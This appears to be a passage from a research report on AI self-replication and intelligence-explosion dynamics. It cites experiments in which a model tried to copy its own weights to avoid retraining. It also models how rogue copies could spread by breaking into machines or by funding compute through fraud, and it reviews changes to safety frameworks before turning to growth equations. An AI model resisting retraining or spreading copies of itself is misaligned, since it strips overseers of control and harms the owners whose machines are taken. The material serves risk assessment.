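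They also did not test whether a model would do any of this without being told to. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication by the end of 2025, but models have tried to copy their weights elsewhere in experiments designed to give them a motive. Air and colleagues cite a study by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests. Without such a trigger, the rate was 0.5 per cent.

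### When unsanctioned copies would multiply

A model that can copy itself once won't necessarily spread. In 2024, METR described a "rogue replication" threat in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. A population of such agents grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one lasting successor before someone shuts it down or it loses access to computing power. Epidemiologists use the same threshold to predict whether an outbreak will grow.

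A model that can copy itself may still fail to make copies that last. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 21 model variants the job of keeping a service running while an automatic process kept shutting parts of it down. The process would also remove any instances added to the original group, so a variant had to set up a separate group that the process didn't touch. Eighteen of the variants made copies in at least some trials, but only seven ever made a separate group, and the best of them did so in 70 per cent of trials. Mistral Small 3.1 made copies in every trial but never made a separate group. These models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better, but counting copies in this test would have badly overstated how many could survive.

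For copies that take over other people's machines, the average number of lasting successors can be written as

R = suitable machines tried per day × chance of success per try × days before shutdown

Suppose each copy finds one suitable machine a day and succeeds 9 per cent of the time, the rate Palisade found at the second step. Suppose it also survives for ten days, the median time companies take to detect an intruder, according to a security report that Air and colleagues cite. Then R is 0.9, and a population of 100 would shrink to about 35 after ten generations. If the copies survived for 15 days, R would be 1.35, and the same population would grow to about 2,000. Modest changes in security or in the models' skill can therefore determine whether the population dies out or keeps growing.

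The figure of one suitable machine a day is a guess, and it is the least certain number in that calculation. If a copy found only one a month, R would be 0.03 and the population would die out almost at once. The constraint is finding suitable machines, not copying speed. Each replication in Palisade's tests took 30 to 60 minutes, which leaves time for at least 240 in ten days if there are enough machines to try. As the copies spread, they would also use up the easiest targets and give defenders a reason to fix the rest.

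Copies could rent computing power instead of stealing it. According to Air and colleagues, a chip that can run the smaller Qwen models costs $1 to $2 an hour, and the pair of chips for the larger one costs $5 to $8. At $1.50 an hour, a copy needs $36 a day to keep running. Suppose it earns $60 a day and must save a month's rent, $1,080, to start a successor. It would save $24 a day and reach that amount in 45 days. A copy that lasted 90 days would leave two successors, while one that lasted 30 would leave none. If competition among copies cut earnings to $40 a day, saving the same amount would take 270 days.

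The copy would probably have to get the $60 through fraud, theft, or a human accomplice with a bank account, because customers could openly buy any honest work it offered from a company running the same model or a better one. An accomplice would also help with identity checks, which every model failed in the original RepliBench tests, although AISI expected better image generators to change that soon. A copy that breaks into machines can avoid both the rent and the identity check, so failing at those tasks doesn't rule out replication.

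The best argument that this will become a serious problem is that the models that can run on one rented chip keep getting better. A population spread over many countries would also have no single off switch, and Air and colleagues add that copies can multiply faster than people investigate incidents. However, the most capable models need far more hardware than one chip, and a rogue one would first have to steal its own weights or recreate them. An alert owner can also notice long file transfers and busy chips. Based on the published tests, most of the models tested seem unable to establish a population that sustains itself, but it would be rash to assume the same of their successors.

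Even a successful population of self-replicating AIs would do little to end a plateau. It would take existing chips from other users rather than add to the supply. Its members would mostly run smaller models on scattered, slowly connected machines, while training a leading model takes many thousands of tightly connected chips. A model could also be good enough to spread without being good enough to improve AI. Unsanctioned spread is mainly a reason to worry about control.

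### How safety frameworks treat replication

AI companies once treated the ability to self-replicate as a major warning sign. Pan and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all placed it at the highest level of risk, though this was already somewhat out of date for Anthropic.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework that ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities. The first version, from September 2023, included autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger a stricter tier of safeguards called ASL-3. According to Air and colleagues, version 2.0 in October 2024 made it a "checkpoint" that did not require ASL-3, and version 3.0 in February 2026 removed it from the list of ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI made a similar change in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, which moved replication from the abilities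 it tracks to those it researches, so replication no longer determines whether OpenAI can release a model.

The published sources give little explanation for these changes. Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy gives no specific reason for downgrading replication (Anthropic, 2026). In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave the general aims of keeping what had worked, improving what hadn't and making its decisions more transparent. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, broadly defends the rewrite on the ground that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. That is a general reason for dropping promises and doesn't show that replication has become less dangerous. Air and colleagues report OpenAI's change without giving a reason.

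There is still a reasonable case for the change. Copying doesn't make a model more capable, and most of the harm that a population of copies could do depends on other abilities, such as hacking, which a company can test directly. Anthropic has kept a threshold for AI research, which covers AI building its successors rather than copying itself. In April 2026 it clarified that this threshold means AI doubling the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, not merely doubling the productivity of researchers.

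But version 3.0 took effect in the same month that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which later installed working copies of Qwen in 81 per cent of Palisade's runs. A release rule at Anthropic or OpenAI couldn't have stopped the models that copied their own weights in those tests, because Alibaba had already published those models for anyone to download. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and notes that these have shaped laws in California, New York and the European Union. If those companies and legislators also drop replication from their lists, AISI and small research groups may be the only ones still measuring it.

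## Find the loop's threshold and speed

Copying adds workers without making any of them better. When AI systems build their successors, the workers themselves improve, so each improvement can help produce the next. This loop may still slow down, because research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. It crosses a threshold when each improvement adds more than enough research effort to offset the added difficulty. Its speed then depends on how long each round takes.

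### From Jones's equation to a threshold

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for technological progress, and several recent models of self-improving AI start from it:

rate of change of A = k × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The sign ^ means "to the power of". For AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the computing power needed to reach a given capability halves. L is the amount of research labour, and k is a constant.

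λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.585, they make progress only 1.5 times as fast, as in the earlier example where each doubling of copies added half. β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. With the same researchers, each doubling of A divides its growth rate by 2^β, so a β of 1 would halve it.

A fixed research staff therefore makes slower and slower progress. Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling of A takes 6 months. Each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before, so the eleventh takes 16 years, which most people would call a plateau. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep growing steadily.

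AI could provide that effort. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is the available computing power, C, multiplied by A, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers when each needs half as much computing. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

rate of change of A = k × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β) = (k × C^λ) × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, everything in the brackets is constant, and the growth exponent is p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is exponential if p = 1. As A grows, the growth rate rises if p is above 1 and falls if p is below 1. The exponent is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, that is, when the labour gained from doubling A outweighs the added difficulty.

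Cunningham and colleagues call growth above the threshold "self-sustaining acceleration", because it needs no extra people or chips from outside. In their more general version of the condition, a one per cent rise in A affects the rate of progress directly, by making further ideas harder or easier to find, and indirectly, by improving the AI that does the research. Whether growth passes the threshold depends on the sum of the two effects. Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6. If a one per cent rise in A adds one per cent to effective research labour, p is 1.2. If it adds only half a per cent, p is 0.8, and the loop slows down even though AI does all the research.

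I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has a gap, because full automation creates the loop but the loop can still be too weak to accelerate.

Many papers use the ratio r = λ/β instead of p. If research labour grows steadily, r is the number of times A eventually doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. p is above 1 exactly when r is, because p − 1 = λ − β = β(r − 1).

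Papers use the letter r for both the ratio and the exponent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for the exponent, which this report calls p. When β is 1, the ratio and the exponent are equal, so a mix-up is easy to miss. When λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the ratio is 2 but the exponent is only 1.3. Using 2 as the exponent in the growth equation would imply that each doubling takes half as long as the last, when it actually takes 81 per cent as long.

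### What the exponent does to each doubling

Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. At p = 1.2 that factor is 0.87, and at p = 0.8 it is 1.15. The table shows how many months A takes to reach various multiples of its starting value if the first doubling takes 6 months in every case.

| Growth in A | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 32-fold | 40 | 30 | 23 |
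| About 1,000-fold | 121 | 60 | 35 |
| About 1 million-fold | 605 | 120 | 43 |
| About 1 billion-fold | 2,542 | 180 | 46 |

In the last column, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 6 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months. A passes every finite level by then, which mathematicians call a singularity.

At p = 0.8, growth keeps slowing but never stops, because the equation has no ceiling. The equation can therefore describe a plateau where too little research effort makes progress too slow to notice, but it would need a damping term, like the one in the logistic curve, to describe a plateau caused by a hard limit.

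The date of the singularity depends heavily on how far p is above 1. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that as p falls towards 1, the singularity moves further into the future but never disappears. At p = 1.01, with the same first doubling of 6 months, it arrives after 72 years. For most of that time, the curve would look like ordinary exponential growth.

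Uncertainty about the exponent therefore makes the date very uncertain. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a range of possible values of r. Among the cases where r is above 1, the median wait for the singularity is about 17 months, but 15 per cent take more than five years and 7 per cent more than ten. The average wait is infinite because a few cases lie extremely close to the threshold.

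### Why nobody expects infinity

The infinity is a sign that the equation has stopped applying. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population data, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. A month before that date, Li and colleagues noted that the population was still finite.

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects A to reach infinity. An infinitely efficient AI would need no computing power. But a model can still be useful over a limited range. If efficiency could rise only 1,000-fold, the p = 1.2 column might hold until about month 35 and then fail. Up to that point, it would still have been a much better forecast than the exponential column, which doesn't reach the same gain until month 60.

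The equation also describes getting more AI labour from the same chips rather than making AI smarter. Ord treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. This is reasonable if the rest of the equation holds, but the equation assumes that a fixed supply of chips can run all the experiments a growing research force needs.

### Starting from a plateau

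If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, but the first could still take decades. Such a slow start is a problem for a loop that has to begin from a plateau.

Suppose λ is 0.6 at the laboratory whose eleventh doubling was going to take 16 years. With β at 0.5, p is 1.1 if AI does the research. If AI researchers replace the human staff one for one, the next doubling takes about 13 years and the one after that about 12. The loop has crossed the threshold, but progress is still too slow to count as breaking the plateau.

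If the AI systems provide 1,000 times as much labour as the old staff, the growth rate rises by a factor of 1,000^0.6, or about 63, and the next doubling takes two and a half months. Copying matters more here than it seemed to when the model stayed the same, because it can provide the jump in labour that gets progress moving, and successor building can then keep progress accelerating. This requires enough chips for all the copies and a plateau caused by a shortage of research effort.

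### Following one improvement round the loop

Mikhail Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, describes the threshold without assuming that AI does all the research. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, follows a small improvement through one round of development and compares its benefit to later research with the difficulty it adds. The result is a reproduction number:

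reproduction number = potential gain × share passed on ÷ hardening

The potential gain is how much an improvement would raise research productivity if nothing got in its way. The share passed on is the part that survives testing, training and deployment, and so helps to produce the next system. Hardening is how much productivity falls because the improvement has used up one of the easier opportunities. Above 1, the effect of an improvement grows from round to round. Below 1, it fades. (This is a different number from the one that determines whether unsanctioned copies spread, which counts surviving copies.)

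In a made-up example, an improvement raises a company's research productivity by 3 per cent, but only half of that gain gets through to the next system. The improvement also makes further research 2 per cent harder, so the reproduction number is 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75. If the company then speeds up its testing and 80 per cent of the gain gets through, the number rises to 1.2.

In that example, the company crosses the threshold without having a more capable model. Burtsev emphasises that the threshold need not fall at human-level AI or any other particular level of capability. A loop can cross it with people still involved, provided they check and adopt the AI's work efficiently. A fully autonomous system could be well below the threshold if most of its research failed the checks. In the simple case where AI does all the research and every gain gets through, the potential gain is λ and the hardening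 is β, so the reproduction number equals r.

Fast progress doesn't prove that the reproduction number is above 1. If a company doubles its human staff and its chips, improvements and difficulties both arrive twice as fast, so the ratio between them stays the same. A rich company could make rapid progress with a reproduction number of 0.5.

A loop that has just crossed the threshold may also look the same as it did before. Suppose the number is 1.1, an improvement takes six months to feed back into research, and hardening alone would cut research productivity at a continuous rate of 100 per cent a year. By Burtsev's approximation, the effect of an extra improvement would take nearly 11 years to double. More staff and chips would shorten that time, but because of the six-month delay, even unlimited resources could not bring it below about three and a half years.

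AI can speed up AI research below the threshold, without the research becoming self-accelerating. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the number stays below 1, yet feedback brings human-level AI 2.7 years earlier and superintelligence 22 years earlier than without it. He chose the inputs to illustrate different types of growth, so the dates aren't forecasts. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is much easier to find than evidence that the research has become self-accelerating.

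### Why the number can fall again

Each research method can produce only limited progress. Burtsev models this as a frontier at a fixed distance, with hardening that rises without limit as AI approaches it. In his weakest scenario above the threshold, the reproduction number changes as follows.

| Share of the distance to the frontier | Reproduction number |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 |
| 20% | 1.06 |
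| 30% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.74 |

The number rises at first because he assumes that a growing share of each gain gets through, then falls as the difficulty rises. It is only slightly above 1, and only for a while, but human-level AI still arrives after about 13 years instead of 24.

This weakens the claim that the loop would break a plateau. If the plateau comes from an exhausted method, the reproduction number is close to zero when the plateau begins, so the loop is weakest when it would have to find a new method. If it found one, it could restart, because a better method moves the frontier outwards and immediately raises the number. Burtsev therefore expects that progress could come in several bursts. The best counterargument is that the AI researchers built up during one burst would still exist when it ended. They could search for a new method in far greater numbers than people can, even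 if the search no longer made them any better at it.

### Laboratories that cross the line together

Companies learn from each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use the same tools. As a result, an industry can be above the threshold even when every company in it is below it.

Suppose two identical laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and each unit of improvement at one adds 0.4 units at the other. If both improve by one unit, each gains 0.7 units from its own work and 0.4 from its rival's, for a total of 1.1 in the next round. If greater secrecy cut the exchange to 0.2, the total would be 0.9 and the gains would fade. For laboratories of different strengths, the combined reproduction number is the spectral radius of a table of the effects within and between them.

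In Burtsev's scenarios, three open laboratories, each below the threshold, go from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years. Three secretive ones take 6.1 years, although they put in more research effort. These figures also depend on inputs he chose. Monitoring companies one at a time could miss an acceleration, because each could truthfully report that its own loop was too weak to accelerate while the industry as a whole was accelerating. Gains can also spread between companies when AI profits pay for more chips.

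### How long each round takes

In Jones's equation, every improvement takes effect immediately. In practice, somebody has to turn an idea into a trained and tested system before that system can help with the next idea. Ord calls the time for one round the generation time, and proves that growth can't reach a singularity unless this time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

His theorem has two conditions, and both must hold:

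1. If the rounds went on forever, their lengths would add up to a finite total.
2. The improvements would add up to more than any limit.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A is finite on that date, however large the improvements are. If the first condition holds, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period, and the second condition ensures that A passes every level before that period ends.

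Rounds can shrink towards zero length without producing a singularity. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on. A thousand rounds take 7.5 years and a million take 14.4, but the total has no limit, so there is no singularity. If round n instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, all the rounds together take about 101 years and a singularity is possible. Yet the lengths of the thousandth round in the two sequences differ by only 7 per cent.

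The theorem doesn't separate dangerous growth from safe growth. In one of Ord's examples, rounds shrink in that second way and the improvements add 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to A. This growth does lead to a singularity, but after a million rounds and more than 13 years, A has risen by only about 14. Suppose instead that every round takes three months and the improvements multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256. This growth can't lead to a singularity, but A grows about 33,000-fold in the first year.

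The second example also shows why generation time differs from doubling time. The time A takes to double falls from 3 months to about 11 days over the year, and would keep falling towards zero, while the generation time stays the same. Outsiders usually see doubling times on a chart, so they could easily mistake this for growth towards a singularity.

Li and colleagues reach a similar result. They keep Jones's equation but assume that AI labour depends on how efficient AI was some fixed time ago. Any delay, however short, rules out a singularity, but growth can still be very fast. With a delay of 3 months and an r of 1.386, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, A would go from 10 to 100 in 6.4 months, to 10,000 in the next 6.4, and to 100 million in the 6.4 after that.

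### Solomonoff's series and a three-month floor

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) described a loop with ever-shorter rounds. He started with computing costs that halved every four years. He argued that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, costs would halve every two years, which would make still more artificial scientists affordable. His equations reached infinity in 4.6 years if a year's budget could buy, at starting prices, as much computing capacity as the whole human computer science community. With a tenth of that budget they took 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5 years.

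He thought such infinities usually meant the equations had broken down, and concluded that infinity was too high. For the middle budget, he settled on growth of at least 100-fold in 11 years.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, tested how much this kind of result depended on optimistic assumptions. In his model, computers produce the knowledge that makes computers faster. Growth is exponential if total computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, but there is a singularity if computing power rises with the square of knowledge. He had expected no singularity in either case.

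In Ord's simplified version of Solomonoff's argument, computing speed doubles in 2 years, so the AI researchers work twice as fast and the next doubling takes 1 year. The one after that takes 6 months, and the infinite series adds up to 4 years. But chip factories and training runs can't become instantaneous. The table shows what happens if no doubling can take less than 3 months.

| Month | No floor | Three-month floor | Original pace |
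|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 48 | Infinite | 32 | 4 |
| 60 | – | 512 | 5.7 |
| 72 | – | 8,192 | 8 |

The floor makes no difference until month 45. After that, speed grows exponentially, doubling every three months and so increasing 16-fold a year. The growth rate no longer rises, but speed still doubles eight times as often as it did at the start.

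This result depends on each round multiplying speed by the same factor. If each round added a fixed amount instead, growth would eventually become linear. If the factor kept rising, growth would stay faster than exponential despite the floor, as in Li and colleagues' model. Ord judges a fixed factor quite plausible, but his theorem doesn't establish it.

### How low the floor might be

Some rounds are already very short, such as when an AI system revises the software wrapped around it. Ord expects these gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same, so the slower rounds matter more.

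The research organisation Forethought looked at one of these, the training of a new model from scratch, in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It found that training a leading model took about three months at the time, and that one to two years passed between leading models. Ignoring training, it roughly estimated that software efficiency would have to double five times before the pace of progress doubled, which corresponds to p = 1.2.

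To double the overall pace, a company must also halve the training time. It can use one doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. The pace of progress then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, which lowers p to about 1.17. In the earlier example, where the first doubling takes 6 months, the singularity moves from month 46 to month 55.

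Retraining matters more if AI takes over research suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. In one version of Forethought's simulation, the time to a singularity rises from 5 months to 16 months if the first training run takes 100 days, and to 10 months if it takes 30 days. The models are rough, and Forethought published them for comment, but they support the view that retraining would slow the loop without stopping it, as long as training runs can keep getting shorter.

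Ord expects that they can't. His objection is strong in principle, but how much it matters in practice depends on the minimum training time. If training time halves with every six doublings of efficiency, a three-month run would shrink to about three weeks after twelve doublings. If three weeks were the minimum, the acceleration would end there, with AI about 4,000 times as efficient as at the start and progress four times as fast. A minimum of one day would hardly matter, because efficiency would have to rise several hundred billion-fold to reach it. Nobody knows the minimum, and it may depend less on the training itself than on the experiments and safety tests around it.

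### From one plateau to the next

Ord uses the floor and the ceiling to lay out a likely sequence of phases for an intelligence explosion. The table shows these phases for the three-month example, with an added ceiling of one million.

| Phase | What happens | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do the research, and growth is exponential | Doubling every two years |
| 1 | AI takes over, each round gets shorter and the growth rate climbs | Doubling time falls from two years to three months by month 45 |
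| 2 | Rounds can't get any shorter, so growth is exponential again, at machine speed | Doubling every three months |
| 3 | AI approaches the ceiling and progress levels off | Slowing is obvious by half a million, around month 90 |

Only phase 1 is a J-curve. It lasts less than four years here and produces a 16-fold gain. Most of the total gain comes in phase 2. At the original pace, reaching half a million would take 38 years instead of seven and a half.

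The sequence ends on a new plateau but begins with steady exponential growth. It shows how AI could speed up progress already under way, which is easier than restarting progress that had stopped. To apply it to a plateau, someone would have to explain what started the first few rounds. In the earlier example, the 1,000-fold increase in labour started them.

### What early measurements can't settle

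Ord argues that a company can't predict what comes next by measuring p over the past year unless it makes strong assumptions about the equation, because a singularity depends on the whole future course of growth.

Suppose a measure of AI capability rises by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. In the equation with a fixed exponent, a percentage growth rate that keeps rising always leads to a singularity. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, capability would never reach a singularity, though it would still rise about 310-fold in the first year.

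The problem is the assumption that the exponent is fixed. Moravec found that a slightly different equation, in which x grows at a rate of x × (1 + log x), gives growth far faster than exponential but no singularity. Ord discusses a similar formula, A × log A, and thinks it could apply if each researcher became a little more productive as the number of colleagues grew. The exponent of A × log A, measured locally, is about 1.14 when A is 1,000 and about 1.07 when A is a million. Both values are above 1, so an observer who assumed that either was constant would wrongly predict a singularity.

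The exponent can also fall below 1. Cunningham and colleagues warn that acceleration may not last, because a shortage of people, chips or data may weaken the loop as it grows. A measured value is still some evidence for an explosion if it is above 1, and against one if it is below. Ord suggests also looking at how the value has been changing.

Even the simpler task of telling acceleration from steady growth takes time. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an ideal observer would need to see. The observer knows the starting pace and exactly how strong the acceleration would be, sees every improvement as it arrives, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of error in either direction. At p = 1.2, if each improvement doubled A, the observer would need to see about a dozen. By then A would have grown several thousand-fold, and less than a fifth of the expected time to the singularity would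 remain.

If each improvement added only 5 per cent, the observer would need about 70 of them, but by then A would have grown only 30-fold and about half the time would be left. Frequent small measurements therefore give earlier warning than occasional big model releases. Real observers would do worse in both cases, because they don't know the starting pace exactly and can't see every improvement.

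Generation times should be easier to measure, because companies know when their training runs start and finish. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report them, especially for a model's initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows. If they were falling quickly, the loop could be speeding up even while published test scores looked flat. If they had stopped falling, any further acceleration would have to come from larger gains in each round.

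## Estimate how strong the loop is today

If AI did all the research on AI, progress would speed up by itself as long as r, the return to research, stayed above 1. People still do much of that research, so nobody can observe the fully automated loop. Researchers have instead estimated r from the years when people did nearly all the research, and have tried to estimate how much extra research today's AI adds.

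### Estimating r from past research

When algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily for long enough, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, both measured in doublings per year. If efficiency doubles every 9 months and research effort every 12, r is 12 ÷ 9, or about 1.3.

Researchers measure efficiency by comparing the computing power used to train models that reached the same score at different dates. They usually measure effort by counting the people working in the field, which ignores how good those people are. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gathers estimates of r from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI.

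| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last row is a very rough comparison of a 28 per cent yearly improvement in the median type of algorithm with growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Image recognition has the best data, but even there the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, which includes the threshold.

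These figures leave out the more capable models that efficient training lets companies build, and the improvements companies make after the main training run. With both included, Forethought guessed that r was between 1 and 4. It then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made the historical gains while their supply of chips was growing every year, and a loop that ran on software alone would not have that growth.

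Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025) goes through the adjustments one at a time, starting from image recognition.

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | Efficiency gains also make models more capable | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | Companies improve models after the main training run | 4 |
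| Reduce by a quarter | Chips for experiments stop increasing | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Bigger computers no longer open up new easy gains | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | Returns get worse between now and 2030 | 1.2 |

The fraction 9/16 compares two measurements of how fast image recognition became more efficient. Efficiency doubled every 9 months by Epoch AI's method, but every 16 months when OpenAI tracked a single fixed level of performance. The other adjustments involve more guesswork. For example, doubling r for capability is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Using 1.7 would lower the final r to 1.02, and using 2.5 would raise it to 1.5.

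Forethought therefore uses a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6, and treats each doubling within it as equally likely. This puts about 58 per cent of the probability above 1, so Forethought's estimate of a roughly 60 per cent chance that progress would keep accelerating comes mostly from its choice of range.

### How much progress would fit into a year

Forethought used that range to simulate AI taking over all of a company's AI research. In the simulation, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher. Each is as capable as the person it replaces and thinks 30 times as fast. The number of chips stays fixed. Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, then speeds up or slows down depending on r. r falls steadily to zero as software approaches a ceiling between 6 and 16 factors of ten above its starting point.

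The table shows how often the simulated surge packed several years of AI progress, at recent rates, into a short period.

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

A check by hand suggests that the one-year figures depend mainly on the initial jump. Forethought credits software with half of recent progress, so with chips fixed, software must improve six times as fast to fit three years of progress into one, and 20 times as fast to fit in ten. Forethought's range gives a 60 per cent chance that the initial jump is at least sixfold and a 17 per cent chance that it is at least 20-fold. The one-year figures would have been almost the same if software progress had jumped to a new rate and stayed there.

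Feedback matters more over four months, because at a steady speed the chance of three years' progress would be only 21 per cent, and the chance of ten years' progress would be zero.

Estimates of the jump's size rest largely on opinion. Five researchers Forethought surveyed expected AI of this kind to speed up overall progress by a factor of 2 to 20. Their geometric mean was 5, which corresponds to 10 for software alone. Forethought chose a median of 8 to be cautious, and it has little confidence in its specific numbers.

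With the median values, the acceleration ends fairly soon, when r has fallen from 1.2 to 1. By then software has improved about 70-fold, which is a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, measured in factors of ten. Progress then slows but remains much faster than before AI took over.

All of this assumes that progress is already fast. At the stalled laboratory, where the eleventh doubling would take 16 years, an eightfold speedup would still leave a two-year wait.

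### Faster software, less certain causes

The estimates of r for language models assumed that the training compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed the published estimates and concluded that the compute needed was probably falling to a tenth each year, with an 80 per cent range from a half to a fiftieth.

This correction would roughly double r if research effort stayed the same, because the formula for r compares numbers of doublings, and a tenfold gain contains about 2.1 times as many doublings as a threefold one. Ho thinks the increase should be larger, at several-fold, but doubling an r of 1.2 would still put it well above the threshold.

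But the tenfold figure is shaky. The estimates Ho reviewed have error ranges from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. In one of his own papers, Ho assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. The critic Parker Whitfill calculated that this assumption could have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was.

Tenfold yearly progress also seems too large for the changes people can identify. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model would be about a million times as efficient to train, yet their designs are fairly similar. Ho suspects that much of the difference in efficiency comes from better training data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars. If so, estimates of r that count only researchers leave out a large part of the effort and are too high.

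Some of the rest may come from methods that work better on bigger computers, which would not help a loop running on fixed hardware. For these reasons, Ho thought a software-only explosion was less likely than he had before, despite the faster progress.

### Is the loop accelerating already?

Forethought's r describes a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop that exists now, with people still in it, is strong enough to accelerate by itself. They follow a small gain in algorithmic efficiency round the loop and multiply three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one thing caused by a one per cent change in another:

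strength of the loop = return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is above 1.

Here r is again the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year. Growth in research effort is an average of the growth in its inputs, weighted by how much companies spend on each. Each year, staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown by a factor of two to three, and the supply of chips by a factor of about 3.3. Both figures are close to three, so the weights make little difference and effort also roughly triples. Since efficiency and effort grow at about the same rate, r is about 1.

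The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. It treats capability as the exponential of the index, so each extra point multiplies capability by the same amount. On that scale, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by about 6.5%, and doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. These estimates come from the relationship between training compute and index scores, assuming that doubling efficiency is as good as doubling compute.

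The missing term is how much each additional index point increases research effort. For the product to reach 1, each point must increase effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. At that rate, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, which doubles research effort. With r at 1, that is just enough to double efficiency again in the same time.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore be at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

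To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that they produced four times as much with Claude. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. At that rate, the loop would be a little over half as strong as it needs to be, but Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

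### How easily the verdict changes

The next table adds calculations that Cunningham and colleagues did not publish, using the same formula with other values. A strength above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration.

| Growth in research effort over 16 points | Growth per point | Strength if efficiency triples each year | Strength if efficiency rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 13% | 0.84 | 1.77 |
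| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 1.6-fold | 3% | 0.19 | 0.40 |

If efficiency rises tenfold a year, as Ho believes, while effort still triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold drops from 15 to about 7 per cent. The original estimate of 9 per cent is then above the threshold, so the loop is already accelerating by itself. With a twofold uplift it isn't, whichever column is right. AI would need to have multiplied research effort nearly twelvefold over those 16 points to reach the 15 per cent threshold, but only about 3.2-fold to reach the 7 per cent one.

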